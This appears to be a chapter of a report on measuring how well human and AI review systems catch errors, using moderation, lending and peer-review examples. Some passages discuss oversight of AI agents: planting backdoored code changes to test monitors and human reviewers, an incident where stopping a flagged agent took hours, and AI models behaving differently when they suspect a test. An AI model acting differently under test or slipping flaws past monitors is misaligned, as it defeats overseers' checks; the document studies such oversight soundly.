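The NHS arbitration study followed the women for 39 months, long enough to count the arbitrators' mistakes. Most organisations judge their review systems on figures they can get sooner, usually the overturn rate and the level of agreement, but both can rise while the decisions get worse.

### How overturn rates and agreement mislead

Meta told the Oversight Board that the overturn rate was cross-check's "efficacy rate". It wanted a high rate, because a rate of zero would mean that it was checking the wrong posts. The rate is a fair way to judge Meta's selection of posts, but as the Board pointed out, it does not show whether the final decisions were correct.

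Consider three invented platforms. Each removes 10,000 posts, and each has an upper tier that re-reviews 100 of the removals and reverses 40.

| Platform | Wrong removals among the 10,000 | Wrong removals among the 100 | Right removals reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds its mistakes well | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Makes poor first decisions | 4,000 | 40 | 0 | 3,960 |
| Has a lenient upper tier | 50 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

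All three platforms report an overturn rate of 40%. The lenient upper tier leaves more errors than there were before its review. To tell the platforms apart, someone has to check a sample of the removals that nobody escalated, and someone outside the upper tier has to recheck its reversals.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI that writes and tests software, suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the AI with how often the AI is wrong. It argues that a person who never overrules an AI with a known error rate isn't really reviewing it. The comparison detects reviewers who never object, but it can't show that a reviewer is good. In the invented example, a reviewer who objected at random to 50 of the 1,000 decisions would match the AI's error rate but catch only two or three of its 50 errors.

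Agreement has similar problems. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) checked AI-generated labels against a human review of 688 decisions. Kappa was 0.917 at first and 0.967 after the disagreements were resolved. Resolving disagreements raises agreement whether or not the new answers are better, so the first figure is more informative.

High agreement may also mean that the second reviewer copies the first. An organisation can test for this using cases with known answers, by showing some second reviewers a wrong first verdict and others none. If second reviewers are right 80% of the time without a verdict and 55% of the time with a wrong one, the wrong verdict lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points.

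Checking only disputed cases is the most serious mistake, because the overturn rate can be the same for a good team and a bad one. Of the two invented teams from earlier, the one with unrelated errors sends the upper tier 187 disputes, of which 16 concern real AI errors. The team with an error correlation of 0.5 sends about 94, of which 8 do. An infallible upper tier therefore overturns 8.6% of the disputed AI decisions in both cases, but the first team has let 2 AI errors through unnoticed and the second has let through 6.

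### Five methods and their limits

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases with known answers | How many known errors the system catches, and where it loses the others | How it handles errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Random re-review of undisputed cases | How many errors everyone accepted | Errors that the auditors also miss |
| The same cases sent to two panels | How much a verdict depends on who gives it | Which panel is right |
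| Random assignment to review designs | Whether one design causes better results | Small differences, unless the trial is very large |
| Long follow-up of outcomes | Which verdicts later turned out to be wrong | What would have happened after the opposite decision |

### Planting cases with known answers

To test how AI companies review the work of their own AI agents, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers behind them. It cites two precedents from the US. Airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and counts how many they spot, and clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

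Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has said it didn't evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. If the company planted flaws only in the agents' ordinary work, few would reach a person, and it would learn little about its reviewers. It would need to plant some flaws in that work to test the whole chain and others directly in the human queue to test the reviewers. Adding five planted transcripts a week to that queue would give 260 results in a year, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 5 percentage points either way. An organisation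 comparing two designs needs roughly 300 planted cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 70%.

The catch rate will probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted cases should therefore look like ordinary ones and arrive at ordinary times. Some should contain no error, since otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

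People who design tests also misjudge which errors are hard to find. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted errors in 30 recent scientific papers and graded them as subtle, clear or blatant. In the astrophysics papers, the AI reviewers found 54% of the subtle errors in the "general issues" category but only 41% of the clear ones. The subtle errors were slips such as typos, while the clear ones included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. An organisation can avoid some of this guesswork by testing reviewers on real mistakes from its own past. It should also report catch rates by type of error, because a reviewer who catches most wrongly removed jokes may still miss the same coded threats as the AI.

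A planted test is more informative with a comparison group. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit, and compared reviewers who had AI recommendations with reviewers who didn't. When the AI was wrong, the assisted reviewers tended to get slightly fewer cases right than the unassisted ones. Without the unassisted group, the study would have shown that reviewers corrected some of the AI's errors, but not that the recommendations also led them to adopt others.

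### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers' overlap gives a cheap estimate of how many errors exist. Ecologists count fish in much the same way: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. For reviewers, the formula is

estimated total errors = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

In the invented example, each reviewer finds 40 of the AI's errors. If their own errors are unrelated, they have 32 finds in common:

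40 × 40 / 32 = 50

This is the correct total. If the correlation is 0.5, they have 36 in common:

40 × 40 / 36 ≈ 44

The undercount of 6 matters because the estimate suggests that the two reviewers, who found 44 different errors between them, missed almost nothing, when they actually missed 6. The method underestimates the total most when reviewers share blind spots, so its result is best read as a minimum.

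The formula also works only with confirmed errors rather than raw objections. Each invented reviewer objects to 135 decisions, and if their errors are unrelated, about 42 of those objections overlap. With these figures, the formula would give about 440 errors instead of 50. Someone has to check the objections first, including those that both reviewers made.

A random audit works whether or not the reviewers' errors are correlated. An auditor takes AI decisions that both reviewers approved and judges them again without knowing the earlier verdicts. If the errors are uncorrelated, both reviewers approve about 772 decisions, of which 2 are wrong. If the correlation is 0.5, they approve about 818, of which 6 are wrong. An audit of 1,000 such approvals, collected over several batches, would find about 2.6 errors on average with uncorrelated errors and 7.3 with a correlation of 0.5.

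Chance can easily hide that difference. The better team has about a 12% chance of showing five or more errors, and the worse team has about a 15% chance of showing four or fewer. An audit of 200 approvals would find no errors about 60% of the time for the better team and 23% of the time for the worse one. To have an 80% chance of telling the teams apart, the organisation would need to audit about 3,500 approvals from each.

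As a rule of thumb, if an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 200 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which is higher than either team's.

All of this assumes a perfect auditor. Suppose instead that the auditor catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 1% of correct decisions. In 1,000 approvals from each team, the auditor would report about 12 errors for the better team and 16 for the worse one, but about 10 of the reported errors for each team would be correct decisions. A second auditor should check every reported error before anyone uses the total.

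### Comparing panels and designs

Sending the same cases to two separate panels gives a lower limit on their average error rate. If the panels disagree on 10% of cases that have a right answer, at least one must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be far higher, because both panels may also be wrong on cases where they agree. The test works best for finding out whether a user's result depends on which panel is available.

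To compare review designs, an organisation can randomly assign cases or teams to each and check the results in the same way. The smaller the difference between the designs, the more cases it needs. In the earlier example, having an infallible senior reviewer settle disputes left about 12 errors per 1,000 decisions, while a majority of three left about 32. A trial would need about 800 fully checked decisions per design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Requiring both reviewers to object left about 28 errors, and distinguishing that from 32 would take roughly 25,000 decisions per design. When the difference is that small, a team should probably pick the cheaper design, unless the two harm different people.

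Randomizing individual cases can also contaminate the comparison, because a reviewer who works blinded on some cases and unblinded on others may carry habits from one to the other. Randomizing whole teams avoids this, but a trial with six teams has only six units to compare, however many cases they review.

Outcomes provide evidence from outside the system, but the decision can change or hide them. If a lender rejects an application, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. If a police visit prevents an attack, the referral may look like a false alarm. Follow-up is therefore more trustworthy for cases where the organisation did nothing. But an organisation that counts only the harm after dismissed warnings will gradually come to act on every warning.

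### What random selection showed at LendingClub

Researchers can measure what human review adds to an algorithm's decisions when cases are selected for review at random. LendingClub, a large US lending platform, used an algorithm to set interest rates and had people verify some applications. It chose some borrowers for verification at random, even when they didn't need it. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) used this practice to study loans from 2007 to 2020. It compared borrowers who had gone through human review with borrowers who had not but whose recorded credit profiles were identical.

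The reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate, so the reviewers had apparently noticed real risks. The higher rates alone would not have shown this, because overcautious reviewers could also have raised them.

The reviewers might instead have caused the defaults that they seemed to foresee, because a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate the two effects, and concluded that the adjustments mainly reflected better screening.

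The researchers suggest that people processed the same information differently from the algorithm. That may be only part of the explanation, because LendingClub's staff also checked facts, for example by contacting employers, and may have learned things that the algorithm had no data on. LendingClub also verified some borrowers for specific reasons, and matching can remove only differences recorded in the data. The researchers acknowledge that the higher rates may also have reflected some caution, in which case borrowers who would have repaid anyway paid more because of it.

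The algorithm is old, so the result is weak evidence of how much people would add to a current system, but the method is worth copying. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) shows how much harder the question is to answer without random selection. It studies a Chinese small-business lender that relied on people until 2020, on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and then on loan officers with AI recommendations. The lender brought people back partly to reach new kinds of clients and partly in response to a cap on interest rates, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of human review with the effects of the new clients and the cap.

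A moderation team could send a random tenth of its undisputed AI decisions to a reviewer and compare them with the rest. It would need to judge both groups by the same blind audit, since the reviewers' own verdicts can't show whether the reviewers were right.

### How much escalation yields

The yield of escalation is the share of escalated cases in which the upper tier changes the verdict. The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues (November 2026) gives unusually complete figures, although all the judges were AI models. AI reviewers commented on papers containing planted errors, and then three other AI models voted on whether each review had detected each error. If the vote was ambiguous or the judges weren't confident, the case went to a single AI judge that had the full paper.

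The system escalated 34.9% of 4,084 verdicts, or about 1,425. The upper judge confirmed the original majority in 92.3% of those cases and reversed it in about 110, or one in 13. Escalation therefore reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts.

A low yield can mean that the escalation triggers are too broad. Only 6.5% of the votes were split, so at least 28% of all verdicts were escalated because of uncertainty alone. Escalating only split votes would have cut the upper judge's work by about four-fifths. Whether that would be wise depends on how many of the 110 reversals came from split votes, so an organisation should record the yield of each trigger separately.

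It can also mean that the upper tier repeats the lower tier's mistakes. In the benchmark, the upper judge was the same model as one of the three original judges, so its confirmations were not independent. One of the researchers also judged one paper without seeing the AI verdicts, and agreed with 127 of the 132 verdicts. In all five disagreements, the AI panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. One paper is too little to estimate an error rate, but five mistakes in the same direction are consistent with the judges sharing a tendency to be too lenient.

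A yield of one in 13 isn't necessarily bad, since even the infallible senior reviewer in the invented example has a yield of only one in 12. If each review takes five minutes, correcting an error takes about an hour of senior time. That is little time to spend on a missed cancer or a credible threat, but far too much for most spam. The yield can also vary widely between cases, so before cutting escalations, a manager should check the yield of the weakest cases that are still escalated.

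### When there is no true answer

In the same benchmark, judging was much easier with an answer key. The correlation between the AI judges' votes was 0.90 to 0.93 when they had a list of the planted errors, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide whether a criticism of an unaltered paper was a real but minor issue or a false alarm.

Many moderation decisions are like that second task. An organisation can ask experts to write an answer key for them, but this may only hide the problem. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, cautions that the human labels in its own experiment were judgements and might be wrong. It adds that agreement among several versions of one model family isn't independent evidence. Scoring reviewers against human labels of this kind partly measures how closely they agree with the people who wrote the labels.

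The organisation can start by separating questions of fact from questions of policy. Whether a post quotes a song is a question of fact, so planted cases can test whether reviewers notice the quotation. Whoever owns the rule has to decide whether quoted lyrics should count as threats. Tests can then show whether reviewers apply that decision, but not whether it was right.

When a rule doesn't settle a case, it is reasonable to measure how consistently reviewers decide it. If 60% of reviewers would remove a post, two panels of three would reach the same verdict only about 54% of the time, barely more than chance. If 90% would remove it, the panels would agree about 95% of the time. Sending a sample of cases to two panels therefore shows which rules make a user's result depend heavily on which panel reviews the case. After clarifying a rule, the organisation can repeat the test to check whether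 the change worked.

However, consistency should not become the target. Under a rule to remove every post containing the word "kill", the panels would agree almost perfectly, but they would also remove many jokes and song lyrics. The people the rule affects need a say in whether its results are acceptable, for example by judging a sample of both removed posts and posts left up.

### Testing whether dissent works

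The tests described so far do not show whether a reviewer's objection reaches someone who can act on it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers could change outcomes, as well as how good their overrides were. An organisation can do this by planting disputes.

One way to test a review design is for a few reviewers to enter objections to cases with known answers, without telling the people above them. Under the earlier invented percentages for the path of a dissent, about 49 of 100 sound objections would change the outcome. The test would show where the other 51 stopped, including the 18 lost at the largest drop, when somebody decided whether to pass them on. It also needs mistaken objections, because otherwise an upper tier that accepted everything would look ideal. It doesn't show whether reviewers normally feel free to object, since the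 volunteers have been asked to. For police referrals and other irreversible steps, somebody must be ready to stop a planted case before it leaves the organisation.

Another measure is the share of real dissents that receive an answer with reasons. Someone outside the decision should read a sample of the answers, because a reply such as "reviewed, no change" gives no reason. The share should be calculated from all recorded dissents, or it will leave out objections that nobody opened.

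Average time to decision can also mislead if it covers only closed cases, because those still waiting may be the slowest. Dividing the time into stages, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI agents, can help show where delays occur. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Hiring more reviewers to read flags sooner would have saved at most three minutes.

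Drills can show what happens when many dissents or flags arrive at once. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to read them all. They would presumably read faster in an emergency, and a drill would show how much faster and what they began to miss.

What happens after a dissent is overruled is the most valuable measure, but it takes the longest to collect. An organisation should compare these outcomes with those of similar cases to which nobody objected. If harm is more common after overruled dissents, those dissents contained information that the upper tier failed to use. Small numbers limit this method too. If no violence followed 30 overruled requests to call the police, the true rate of violence in such cases could still be nearly 10%.

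There seems to be no published field evaluation of dissent flags, which are markers showing later reviewers that someone disagreed with a decision. More broadly, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight of AI either uses artificial tasks in controlled studies or is largely conceptual.

A platform could run such an evaluation on its appeals. When the original reviewers had disagreed, it would tell a random half of the appeal reviewers about the disagreement and withhold this information from the rest. It would also include planted cases with known answers, to learn whether the information helps people find wrong removals or only makes them restore more posts.
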